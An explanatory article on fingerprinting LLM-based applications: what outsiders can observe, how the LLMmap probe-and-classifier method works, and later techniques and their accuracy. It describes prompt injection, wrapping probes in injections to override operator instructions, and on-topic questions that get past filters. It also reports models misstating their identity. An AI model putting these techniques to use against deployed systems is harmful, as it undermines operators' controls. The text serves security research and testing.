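# Reconnaissance and fingerprinting of deployed language-model systems

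## What an outsider can observe of a language-model application

In computer security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a system before attacking it or, with the owner's permission, testing it. Fingerprinting is a form of reconnaissance in which the observer infers a hidden property of a system, such as its software version, from how the system behaves. Security researchers now apply both practices to products built on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text one fragment at a time in response to the text they receive. An outsider who studies such a product usually wants to know which model it runs, what instructions and tools the operator has given the model, and how the product displays the model's output. Operators seldom publish this information, but most parts of the application leave traces that a visitor can see.

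### From a customer's question to the displayed answer

Suppose an online shop sells camping equipment and has an assistant in a chat window on its website. A customer writes that her tent has not arrived, and asks whether she could return it after using it once. The shop is fictional, but its parts are real. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made components that website owners use to add a commercial model to their pages.

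The first trace is visible before the customer types anything, because the page's source code contains markers specific to the plugin. Kaya and colleagues searched for such markers in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 10,417 sites with one of the 17 plugins in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. A marker is weak evidence of a working assistant, because only 125 of the 200 sites they checked by hand had a chatbot that replied.

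When the customer sends a message, it goes either to the shop's own server, which forwards it to a model vendor such as OpenAI, or to the plugin company, which deals with the vendor for the shop. She can inspect everything her browser sends and receives. With eight of the plugins, this included the earlier messages of the conversation, which the browser sent again with each new message and the server accepted without checking whether they had been altered.

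The server now assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions, such as to help the shop's customers, be friendly and decline other subjects. The conversation follows, with any documents the application has looked up. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain that a template joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which only special markers separate the operator's instructions from the user's words and from outside data. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker can type this text into the application (direct injection) or plant it in an email, web page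 or document that the application later reads (indirect injection).

The customer can't see the system prompt, but it affects the assistant's name, its tone and above all its refusals. If she asks for a poem and the assistant declines, the most likely cause is the shop's own instructions. Kaya and colleagues recovered the system prompts of 219 live chatbots, all using the most popular plugin, and 97% contained an instruction to reject questions outside the chatbot's intended scope. A refusal to help with something dangerous more probably comes from the vendor's training of the model, so it is better evidence of which model the shop is using.

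To answer the question about returns, the application needs the shop's policy. Most plugins supply it by retrieval, which means searching the shop's stored documents for passages that match the question and adding them to the model's input. The chatbot's answers can then reveal what those documents contain. Kaya and colleagues found 36 shops that displayed customer reviews on their product pages, and asked each shop's chatbot about a particular customer's complaints. Thirteen chatbots gave specific details from the reviews. That is probably an undercount, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The finding also means that an outsider who can post a review on such a site can add text to the model's input.

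The model then writes its reply by repeatedly drawing the next token from a set of probabilities. Sampling settings control the draw, and the best known is temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks others more often. The plugins typically set temperature to 0 or 0.2, so a shop's chatbot may repeat itself quite closely, although an outsider doesn't know the setting. A reply's word choice, length and layout all give some evidence of which model wrote it. Banner grabbing, the practice of asking a system to state its own name or version, works less well because many models give a wrong name. Kaya and colleagues tried asking for the date at which the model's knowledge ends, but soon stopped using this to identify models because many chatbots gave a date from the shop's documents or instructions instead.

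### Tools, errors and display

The shop's order database records where the tent is, but the model cannot open the database by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function, in this case an order lookup. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, carries out the request, returns the result to the model and determines when to stop. The customer can infer that the tool exists because the reply contains a delivery date that is not in any public document.

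An outsider can sometimes see a chatbot's tools without having to infer them. The most popular plugin in Kaya and colleagues' sample listed a chatbot's active tools in the code of the chat window, and its network traffic exposed the arguments and raw result of each tool call. From the page code alone, the researchers counted 144 chatbots with tools in April 2025, two months after the plugin introduced them. Web search (43 chatbots) and appointment booking (40) were the most common ready-made tools, and 42 chatbots had tools that their developers had written. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to identify attacking agents, lists three subtler traces that harnesses leave: whether the harness masks passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, how long it lets a command run, and whether it runs several tool calls at once.

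Many applications now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes as an open standard for communication between language models and external systems. An MCP server offers tools and data, and a connected application can request a list of them. In the version released in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an application can also request a server's capabilities before doing anything else, and each request identifies the application that sends it. The protocol is thus designed for applications and servers to disclose information to each other. The tent customer does not ordinarily benefit from this, because she only exchanges messages with the assistant, and only the harness connects to the server.

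Operators may also place separate filters before and after the model to block forbidden questions or answers. An outsider who receives the same sentence, word for word, in response to very different questions may have triggered a filter, but can't be sure, because some system prompts also dictate a fixed sentence for questions the assistant should not answer.

Error messages can reveal details of an application more directly than the model's output does. Among the 200 sites that Kaya and colleagues checked by hand, 37 had a chat window that appeared but did not work. In 13 of these cases, the shop had used up its OpenAI quota, and the error message inadvertently disclosed the vendor's name to any visitor who read it. In two others, the vendor had retired the model.

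Response metadata is data sent with an answer that isn't part of its text. Vendors' programming interfaces commonly return the model's name and a token count with each reply, but the customer's browser receives these only if the shop's server passes them on. Timing is harder to interpret, because a long pause may mean that the harness was querying the order database or that the network was slow.

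The last step is rendering, in which the user interface turns the model's text into links, images and formatted pages. If a list appears with bullets instead of raw asterisks, the interface converts formatting marks. Whether it also loads images matters more for security, because a browser that displays an image from another server sends that server a request.

### The comparison with operating-system fingerprinting

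Network security has a much older version of the same problem. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented a tool that identifies the model behind an application from eight answers. The tool takes its name from Nmap, a program that scans computer networks. In 1998, Nmap's author described how it recognised a remote machine's operating system, and its current system for doing so dates from 2006.

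The method works because the standards for internet traffic leave some details open. Two operating systems can both follow the standards and still respond differently to an unusual packet (a packet is the unit in which data crosses a network). Nmap sends up to 16 probes designed to bring out such differences. A probe, here and with language models, is an input sent to draw out a revealing response. One difference is the starting value of a counter that every packet carries and each router on the way reduces by one. Most systems start the counter at 32, 60, 64, 128 or 255, and few machines are more than 20 routers away, so a packet that arrives with the value 117 very probably began at 128. Because this only narrows down the possible operating systems, Nmap combines dozens of such attributes into a fingerprint and compares it with a database which, according to Nmap's *OS Detection*, holds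 more than 2,600 known fingerprints.

Nmap's *Chapter 8. Remote OS Detection* explains why attackers and administrators identify a remote machine's operating system. An attacker who knows of a flaw in Solaris versions 7 to 9 can rule out a machine that runs version 10. An exploit often has to match the operating system exactly, and a wrong guess may crash the service and end the attempt. The network's administrator can run the same scan to find machines that still need a patch.

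Language models are a less obliging target. An operating system gives much the same response to the same packet every time, so a lookup in a table can be enough. The LLMmap paper represents an application's answer as

$$o \sim s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q))$$

where *q* is the question, *v* the unknown version of the model, *o* the answer, and *s* the prompting configuration: everything around the model that changes its answers, including the system prompt, the sampling settings, retrieval, and prompting frameworks such as an instruction to reason step by step. The sign ~ means that the answer is a random draw. The observer wants *v* and sees only *o*, which varies by chance and also with an *s* that the operator chose and keeps private. The same model may sound like a solemn bank clerk on one site and a cheerful camping guide on another. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained a statistical classifier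 on answers from many simulated applications, where Nmap can compare responses with stored values.

The layers around the model fit the analogy better than they seem to. Nmap's developers have long had to deal with equipment between the scanner and its target. They avoid tests that split packets into fragments, because many firewalls reassemble the fragments and Nmap might then fingerprint the firewall instead of the machine behind it. Someone who probes the camping shop's assistant can likewise end up with a description of its filter. Randomness is the more basic difference, and asking more questions can reduce it only by increasing the risk of detection. Greenwald and Thomas observed the same risk with each additional packet, and showed that one to three well-chosen packets could replace Nmap's default 16. Strange questions to the shop's assistant can likewise end up in a chat log that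 its operator can read.

### Control, visibility and the list of candidates

Fingerprinting methods differ in how much access they require. *AdaptPrint* (2026) uses the term "white-box" for methods that use a model's internal data, such as its weights (the numbers set during training). Black-box methods use only questions and the model's responses. An outsider is normally limited to black-box methods.

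Fingerprinting also varies in what the observer controls and what the observer sees. In active fingerprinting, the observer chooses the inputs, as the tent customer does when she types her own question. In passive fingerprinting, the observer does not choose them, as when someone studies the shop assistant's replies to other people's questions. In blind fingerprinting, the observer sees only the effects of the model's actions and none of its text. *Say Shibboleth* treats control and visibility as separate properties, and its own setting is both passive and blind. The owner of a server under attack by an AI agent sees requests arrive but cannot question the model behind them or read what it writes to itself.

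Accuracy figures also depend on the list of candidates. In closed-set identification, a classifier chooses among the models it was trained on. A plain classifier will name one of these even when the target is a different model. Open-set identification converts the target's responses into a list of numbers, called a signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. The database can grow without retraining, but it may lack the target, and detecting that is a separate task. LLMmap exceeded 95% accuracy among 42 known models in the closed-set case, but this does not mean that it would correctly identify 95% of the assistants on the web.

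Some researchers also use "fingerprint" for a mark that helps a model's owner prove someone else is running a copy without consent. Pasquini and colleagues describe a scheme in which the owner trains the model further before release so that certain secret questions draw a recognisable response, and later puts those questions to a suspect service. "Watermark" is the clearer term for such a mark. *AdaptPrint* distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's intrinsic characteristics, from watermarks, which someone has embedded deliberately. The tent customer had no hand in training the model and doesn't know any secret questions, so the reliability of owners' watermarks doesn't indicate what she can find out.

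### Chat pages and open model servers

The camping shop's assistant is a public chat application. Visitors can reach the model only through a web page (some other products require a login), and the operator's instructions, harness, filters and interface all shape every answer. To identify the model from its answers, visitors have to account for these effects.

Some owners leave a model server open on the internet. This is a machine running software that loads a model and serves its answers to other programs, often with no system prompt or filter in between. The software commonly responds to a simple request with a list of the installed models by name. Reading that list is banner grabbing in its original sense. The names are usually right because they come from the serving software rather than the model's own text, but the owner can rename a model or set up a decoy. Scans for open model servers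 are therefore evidence about exposed machines and the people looking for them. They don't show how well anyone could identify the model behind a shop's chat window.

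## LLMmap: identifying the model from eight answers

Pasquini and colleagues first circulated the LLMmap paper in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) credits LLMmap as the first systematic method for fingerprinting applications built on language models, and several later studies use it as their baseline. The tool sends eight fixed probes to the application, and a classifier uses the eight answers to name a model version.

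The paper treats the application as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns a randomly sampled answer. The attacker tries to identify the exact model version, such as the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, with as few questions as possible.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that the attacker learns only from the text of the answers. The task is sometimes easier in practice, because the camping shop's error messages might reveal the vendor's name. The researchers also assume that one question doesn't affect the answer to the next. A visitor can come close to this by opening a new conversation for each probe.

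### What makes a good probe

A good probe has two properties. The first is that different models answer it differently. To write this down, Pasquini and colleagues use a distance *d*, which is small when two answers are alike and large when they are not, and look for the question

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q),\ \mathrm{LLM}_{v'}(q))\big]$$

Here *v* and *v′* are two model versions, 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs, and "arg max" picks the question with the largest average.

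The second property is that one model keeps giving much the same answer, whatever the operator has put around it:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)),\ s'(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)))\big]$$

This time the model stays fixed, *s* and *s′* are two prompting configurations, and "arg min" picks the question with the smallest average distance.

A question is useful for identifying a model only if the model answers it consistently and other models answer it differently. *AdaptPrint* gives an example of a question that fails each condition. A model will give a stable answer when asked who won a particular Nobel Prize, but almost every other model will give the same one. Requests for a romantic poem produce varied responses, but much of the variation is between poems by the same model.

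Pasquini and colleagues used the formulas as a guide and did not solve them over all possible questions. They suggest that a computer could search for probes this way, but it would have to optimise against many models at once, which would take a lot of computation. Ranking probes one by one can also miss questions that do poorly alone but improve a set, because they separate two particular models or work in one unusual configuration. Strings of random characters were an example.

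### The families of probes

The simplest family consists of questions about the model itself, such as how large its training data was or when its knowledge ends. Models often make up the answer, but this matters little to a fingerprinter because different versions tend to make up different answers. The method depends on the answer coming from the model, not from the shop's own documents.

A second family of probes makes dangerous requests, because each model version words its refusals differently. This wording changes unusually little when the system prompt changes, because refusing takes priority over the operator's instructions about tone or role. The same probes also identify models that were not trained to refuse, since those models simply answer.

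Ethical questions and public controversies work in a similar way, and Pasquini and colleagues call this "weak alignment" (alignment is the training that makes a model helpful and harmless). A model asked whether racism is wrong will usually give a considered reply of some length, which gives the classifier more text to analyze than a one-line refusal does.

Malformed input most closely resembles Nmap's odd packets. For example, models differ in which language they use to reply to a greeting that switches between languages.

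The attacker can also wrap a probe in a prompt injection to reduce the effect of the operator's instructions on the answer. This improves the second property, consistency across configurations. For one question about the model's creator, wrapping raised fingerprinting accuracy by 4%. It had little effect on dangerous requests, where the model's refusal training already overrides the operator's prompt.

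The final set of eight probes draws on all of these families. Two are questions about who made the model or which model it is, and both include an injection. Two more are questions about its training data, and two concern public controversies, one of them with an injection. The last two are a dangerous request and a mixed-language greeting. The most effective single probe was the question about the model's creator, which is a form of banner grabbing.

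### Why banner grabbing fails alone and still helps

It may seem odd that the best single probe asks for something that models so often get wrong. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that gave a false name, family or vendor, and eight of them named OpenAI or one of its products at least some of the time. Some examples are:

| Model | Developer | What it claimed to be |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
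| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| openchat_3.5 | OpenChat | ChatGPT |
| gemma-1.1-7b-it | Google | Jasper or GPT-3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | A DeepMind model |
| aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral, another Cohere model |

A model usually misidentifies itself because its developer trained it on text written by another company's model, including statements about who wrote it. Even when the tested models identified themselves correctly, most gave only their family, such as Llama or Phi, and only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 could give its exact version. An operator can also make the answer unreliable by writing a false name into the system prompt, which takes no technical skill.

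A false answer about a model's identity is as useful to a classifier as a true one if the model gives it reliably. Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi, so the error distinguishes two models from the same family. Google's Gemma models sometimes refused to discuss their architecture, using a sentence that no other model used. The question about the creator was also more reliable across different system prompts than the question about the name, probably because operators often give an assistant a name but less often invent a manufacturer for it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also treats a wrong name and a wrong creator as separate kinds of identity confusion.

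The list of 14 contains only examples, so it doesn't show how common the error is. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (26.8%) claimed at some point to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI. Someone who believed the models' answers would therefore be wrong quite often, even if no operator had tried to mislead them.

A model can misname itself often in one release and rarely in the next. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 recent models with indirect questions, for example hiding a question about the model's identity inside a story or picture, over 90 or 120 conversations per model. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate for Kimi fell from 61% in version K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and for Qwen from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. These drops suggest that a fingerprint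 that relies on a false name may stop working when the vendor updates the model. Krishna and Jain did not measure plain questions, which they assumed the models would answer adequately, so these are not error rates for ordinary banner grabbing.

### From eight answers to a name

LLMmap has to recognise a model from answers it has never seen word for word. It begins with an existing embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LLMmap leaves the embedding model unchanged and uses it to produce 1,024 numbers for the probe and another 1,024 for the answer. It then joins the two lists, and a trained layer compresses the result to 384 numbers.

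The eight compressed lists then go into a small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on. It has three blocks, each of which uses an operation called attention to combine information from the different answers. The transformer also takes a ninth list of 384 numbers, which doesn't represent any answer, and uses it to collect information from the other eight. The input doesn't include the order of the answers, because the order of the probes is irrelevant. In the closed-set version, a last layer converts the ninth list into a score for each of 42 model versions, and LLMmap selects the version with the highest score.

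The classifier is small, with about 8 million trained parameters that take up roughly 30 megabytes, so an ordinary computer can run it. Pasquini and colleagues chose this design over asking a large language model to judge the answers because it was more practical. They gave the classifier the text of the probe as well as the answer so that it could handle a reworded probe, for instance when the operator has blocked the original wording.

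The open-set version leaves off the last layer and keeps the 384 numbers as the model's signature. It also needs a different kind of training. The network receives two sets of eight answers at a time and learns to produce similar signatures if both came from the same model, even under different system prompts, and dissimilar ones if they came from different models. To identify a target, LLMmap computes its signature *x* and compares it with each stored signature *y* by cosine similarity:

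$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. LLMmap reports the model with the most similar signature.

Adding a newly released model to LLMmap takes little work. Someone with access to the model runs the eight probes, preferably under several system prompts, averages the resulting signatures and stores the average under the model's name. Nmap's database also grows this way, as users contribute entries for new systems.

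### Choosing the probes and building the applications

The eight probes came from a pool of about 50, some written by hand and some generated by ChatGPT after it was given the handwritten ones. There are more than 500 million ways to choose eight from 50, so Pasquini and colleagues used a greedy search. They trained a classifier on each probe alone and kept the probe that gave the highest accuracy. Then they tested each remaining probe in combination with it, added the best one, and repeated this step until they had eight. This requires fewer than 400 rounds of training, but it may miss a better combination because the search never removes a probe once it has been chosen.

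Some evidence suggests that a better set of probes exists. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* replaced the greedy search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which selections work well. It reported 93.89% accuracy with three probes, compared with about 90% for LLMmap's first three.

The specialised probes seem to be worth the effort. For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues ran the same search on 30 everyday instructions, such as describing a painting, and on 30 questions that GPT-4o had written to tell models apart. Both sets gave respectable accuracy but did worse than the original eight probes. GPT-4o's questions did better than the everyday instructions, and several resembled the handwritten probes.

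The classifier also needed many examples of each model at work in different applications. Pasquini and colleagues built these in simulation, by combining three ingredients:

- sampling settings, with temperature anywhere from 0 to 1 and a varying penalty on repeated words;
- one of 60 system prompts, such as those of a bank's adviser, a library guide or an online shop's customer service agent;
- in a fifth of cases, either retrieved passages or an instruction to reason step by step.

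They divided each ingredient in half before combining anything, and used one half for training and the other for testing. No system prompt from training could appear in a test, even with a different temperature. Temperature zero was the only value that both halves shared. If they had only kept the exact combinations apart, the classifier could have scored well by recognising the library guide instead of the model. For training, they drew 75 configurations for each of the 42 models, for a total of 3,150 simulated applications and 25,200 answers.

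### How accurate it is

With all eight probes, LLMmap named the right version 95.3% of the time. With three it managed about 90%, and accuracy levelled off after eight. Random guessing among 42 versions would be right about 2% of the time. These are closed-set figures, and the results fall as the task becomes more realistic:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose among 42 versions that the classifier was trained on | 95.3% |
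| Match a signature in the database, target used in training | 91% |
| Match a signature in the database, target left out of training | 81% |
| Say whether the target is in the database at all | 82% |

For the third row, Pasquini and colleagues removed one model, trained the network on the other 41, added the missing model's signature to the database and then tried to identify it. They repeated this for all 42 models. They say this is mainly how people would use such a tool, because users will keep adding new models to an already trained network. The 81% is an average, and accuracy for individual models ranged from 72% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct to 88% for Llama-2-7B.

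The left-out model may still have influenced the choice of probes, so a further test used ten models that had played no part in the design. The average was again about 82%. Five of these models came from families already included in LLMmap, such as Llama and Qwen, and five did not. LLMmap did no better on the familiar families (81.4%) than on the others (82.0%). Including a model's relatives may help the network interpret its answers, but it also adds similar signatures to the database, which LLMmap can mistake for the right one.

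The 82% in the last row is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures, because that task has only two possible answers and guessing would be right half the time on the balanced test that Pasquini and colleagues used. To decide whether a target was unknown, they used a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. They gave it six statistics about the target's distances from all the signatures in the database, including the average, the smallest and the spread. Declaring a target unknown if its nearest signature was too far away didn't work well, because what counts as "far" varies between models.

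### Llama 3 and its fine-tunes

In the closed-set test, LLMmap identified 41 of the 42 models with at least 90% accuracy. The exception was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. LLMmap mostly confused it with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Abacus AI made by fine-tuning Meta's model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and a small amount leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged.

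How much this error matters depends on why someone wants to identify the model. An attack developed on a local copy of the wrong model may still work on the deployed one, since one model descends from the other. But someone checking whether a company has respected the licence of a particular version needs to tell them apart.

Having relatives on the list did not always make a model harder to identify. LLMmap identified the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct 95% of the time, although two of its fine-tuned descendants were among the 42 models. How much the fine-tuning changes the model's replies seems to matter more. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those of five of its descendants. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It behaved much as before on everything else. The furthest was UltraMedical, a version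 trained on medical data. It phrased its refusals differently and claimed that OpenAI made it, which the original never did.

This means that LLMmap can confuse a model with its descendant in one case and fail to link related models in another. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested the second problem by using LLMmap to trace models back to their parents. The true parent ranked first for only 5 of 22 models and in the top three for 11. Pasquini and colleagues did not design the tool to trace ancestry, and 22 is a small sample, but the result suggests that the nearest signature is not reliable evidence of descent.

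### What happens when some models are missing from the database

The chance that a name from LLMmap is correct also depends on how many applications run a model that is not in its database. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 applications, 800 running models in the database and 200 running models outside it. LLMmap first classifies each model as known or unknown, then names only those it classified as known.

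The calculation assumes that the detector is right 82.3% of the time, equally often for known and unknown models, and that when it correctly identifies a model as known, the name is right 91% of the time, as in the test on models used in training. It also assumes that the two kinds of error are independent and that the real applications resemble the simulated ones.

The detector then accepts 658 of the 800 known models (0.823 × 800), and LLMmap names 599 of those correctly (0.91 × 658). The detector also wrongly accepts 35 of the 200 unknown models, and LLMmap misnames all 35 because their correct names aren't available.

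| | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the database | 599 | 59 | 142 | 800 |
| Model absent | 0 | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| All applications | 599 | 94 | 307 | 1,000 |

With the detector, LLMmap names a model for 693 of the 1,000 applications and is right about 599 of them (86%). Without it, LLMmap would name a model for all 1,000 and be right about 728 (73%). The detector therefore makes a name more trustworthy, but the tester loses 129 correct identifications.

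The share of correct names depends more on some of these assumptions than on others. If the 800 known models all joined the database after training, the 81% figure applies, and only 533 of the 693 names are right (77%). If half of the 1,000 applications run unknown models, the share falls to about 75% even with the higher figure. The assumption of equal error rates matters less. Pasquini and colleagues give only the detector's overall accuracy, so it might accept 95% of known models and catch only 70% of unknown ones, which would make about 84% of the names right. If the two rates are swapped, about 89% are right, but LLMmap gives far fewer names.

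It is harder to assess whether the detector's rejections are independent of LLMmap's naming errors. If the detector tends to reject odd-looking answers that LLMmap would have misnamed, the names LLMmap does give are more accurate than the table suggests. But the detector would not help separate Llama 3 from its fine-tune, because the wrong signature is also a close match.

### Newer models and longer instructions

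The 42 models date from 2024 or earlier. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, whose developers have since released several generations of successors. Only six were proprietary, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. For ethical reasons, Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on simulated applications rather than on other people's live services, though they also demonstrated an attack on a real chat program installed on their own machines. The 95% figure therefore comes from older models in simulated applications, and may not carry over to a shop's assistant in 2026.

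The method itself works on newer models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and recent DeepSeek models to LLMmap's list so they could check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and may secretly supply a cheaper one. To test LLMmap, they set up six services of their own, three that supplied the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap was right 96% of the time. It flagged a substitution where there was none 3% of the time and missed a real one 5% of the time.

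This was easier than identifying the model behind a shop's assistant. A reseller states which model it is selling, so the tester only has to check whether that is true, and API access puts fewer layers between the tester and the model. The test was also slightly circular, because Zhang and colleagues modelled their three substitutions on ones that LLMmap had already reported in live services. LLMmap may miss other kinds of fraud more often.

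Before building this test, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap on 24 live endpoints (each being one model as sold by one reseller), and 11 failed. For two of the three resellers offering GPT-5, the answers most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports such an identification but doesn't prove it. One reason, shown in the worked example, is that if the reseller was using a model absent from the list, the nearest match could misidentify that model while still correctly indicating that it wasn't GPT-5.

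*AdaptPrint*, which proposes a rival method, reports less favourable results for LLMmap on 12 newer models, each tested under 18 prompting configurations. When the stored signatures came from a single general-purpose system prompt, LLMmap's first choice was correct in 36.6% of cases, and the right model was among its first five choices in 74%. With signatures gathered under many system prompts, these figures rose to 57.4% and 82%, although this version of the test also had 12 candidates instead of 27.

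Longer instructions are probably part of the explanation. Ten of the 18 system prompts were written in the style of real services and ran to as many as 2,731 characters, whereas the six taken from the LLMmap study had between 129 and 261. A long prompt can outweigh a short question, so the answer depends more on the operator's instructions and less on the model. The comparison with the original 81% isn't exact, because the models, the age of the probes and the candidate lists all differ, and researchers presenting a new method have less reason to get the best out of an old one. Still, the gap between 37% and 57% suggests that a tester should collect signatures under system prompts like the target's, though the tester doesn't know the camping shop's prompt.

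## Model identification after LLMmap: adaptive questions, ordinary conversation and single-model checks

LLMmap's fixed probes don't suit every application. For example, a question about a public controversy looks odd in a camping shop's chat window. Some later tools therefore use questions that fit the application, or analyze its ordinary replies. Others test for something narrower, such as whether an application runs one particular model.

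### Questions that fit the application

*AdaptPrint* describes a tool that uses a second language model to write questions about the target application's subject. For example, the tool might ask a shopping assistant to compare products for a customer with several constraints. Most models answer such a question in the same steps, so one model's answers stay similar, but the wording still varies between models.

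The tool then compares the target with 27 candidate models in three ways:

- In direct probing, every candidate answers the same question as the target.
- In continuation probing, every candidate receives the first part of the target's answer and continues it. The tool compares the result with what the target actually wrote next.
- In follow-up probing, the second language model writes a new question based on the target's answer. The target and the candidates all answer it with the first exchange in view.

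Half of each similarity score depends on meaning, which the tool measures with embeddings, as LLMmap does. The other half depends on wording:

$$J(x,y)=\frac{|G(x)\cap G(y)|}{|G(x)\cup G(y)|}$$

Here *G(x)* is the set of short word sequences in answer *x*, and *J* is the share of all the sequences in two answers that appear in both.

Continuation and follow-up probing are meant to reduce the effect of the hidden system prompt. A candidate model doesn't have that prompt, but the target's answer already reflects it, so giving the candidate part of that answer should make the missing prompt matter less.

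AdaptPrint borrows from computerised exams that choose each question according to earlier answers, but it is less adaptive than its name suggests. It fits its opening questions to the application's subject, and only the follow-up depends on a reply. It does not select the question that would best separate the remaining candidates.

AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time, using three opening questions and three follow-ups, in the test where LLMmap scored 36.6%. Direct probing alone reached 61.6%, so the two methods that build on the target's replies added 19 percentage points. ZeroPrint, the strongest older method, scored 48.1%. In the version with 12 candidates and signatures from many system prompts, ZeroPrint scored 78.2% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. Much of AdaptPrint's lead over ZeroPrint therefore disappears if the tester has a varied set of signatures.

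On-topic questions also get past filters more easily. The developers ran each tool's questions through a filter that blocks off-topic messages, configured for each of the 18 test applications. It blocked 133 of 144 LLMmap probes and 3 of 54 AdaptPrint questions.

AdaptPrint's main weakness is that its accuracy depends on its questions. Individual opening questions gave accuracies between 56.0% and 65.7%. The tool also assumes that one model answers throughout, so it fails if a service sends different messages to different models. It can't store and reuse signatures, because the candidates have to respond to each target's words. With three opening questions and 27 candidates, this takes 405 candidate queries, although the developers put the total cost at about $0.044 per target.

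### Combining probes with ordinary output

An observer can sometimes read an application's replies but can't send it questions. For example, a company might have logs of an AI tool that its employees use. Bhardwaj and Mishra combined this passive evidence with active probing in *Invisible Traces* (2025). They call the passive method "dynamic" and the active one "static".

For the passive method, they trained a text classifier on replies from 14 models to 5,000 everyday prompts, such as requests for summaries or code. For the active method, they trained LLMmap on the same 14 models. Each method gives every candidate model *M* a probability, and a weighted average joins the two:

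$$P_{\text{final}}(M)=\alpha P_{\text{active}}(M)+(1-\alpha)P_{\text{passive}}(M)$$

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the probes more influence. Suppose LLMmap scores Llama at 0.45 and Qwen at 0.40, while the passive classifier scores Llama at 0.20 and Qwen at 0.70. With equal weights, Qwen wins by 0.55 to 0.325. The more confident method affects the result more, which helps only if its confidence is justified. Bhardwaj and Mishra do not report the value of *α* they used.

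They tested the methods on 1,000 simulated applications with new system prompts. With ten responses, the passive classifier was right 79.4% of the time, LLMmap 74.4% and the combination 86.5%. The combination helps because the two methods make different mistakes. The passive classifier recognised Qwen 87% of the time and LLMmap only 70%, but LLMmap was better at recognising Mixtral. The combination scored at least 91.8% for each of eight model families, which is higher than its overall accuracy, so most of its remaining errors are probably between versions within a family, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

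Bhardwaj and Mishra also automated banner grabbing. They used one language model to repeatedly ask the application what it was and another to evaluate the answers and suggest improvements. This identified the model only 31.6% of the time, and adding it to the combination did not improve accuracy.

The passive result may not hold for real logs. The researchers wrote the "ordinary" questions themselves, with help from a language model, and tailored them to each application. They also gave each application only one model, although they note that real services may route requests between several models or use one to edit another's output.

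### Conversation with a second agent

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, wanted to investigate scammers who might notice a strange question and change their behavior. Their "detective" is a small language model that steers an ordinary conversation with the target towards a chosen topic. No single message looks like a probe, but this is still active fingerprinting because the observer controls one side of the conversation.

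White and colleagues separate two tasks. The first, which they call "attribution", is to name the base model or the system prompt from a known list. Most other researchers call this fingerprinting. White and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for the second task, which is to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt, without identifying the model or the prompt. "Matching" is a clearer word for this second task.

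To identify the base model, a simple classifier used counts of words, character sequences and features such as punctuation. It was correct 98% of the time after a few turns, and it distinguished two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy. The test was easier than LLMmap's, because there were only six candidate models and the test conversations came from the same pool of system prompts and topics as the training conversations.

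Identifying system prompts was less reliable. A classifier distinguished two known prompts with 91.4% accuracy on average, but accuracy fell below 80% when one was a paraphrase of the other. Another classifier, which chose among more than two prompts, rarely exceeded 63%. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which is impractical when operators can rewrite their prompts at any time.

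Matching avoids this problem. A neural network takes both conversations as input and scores how likely they are to come from the same agent. White and colleagues trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. In the test, the non-matching agents shared a base model and differed only in their system prompts, so the network could not rely on differences between models.

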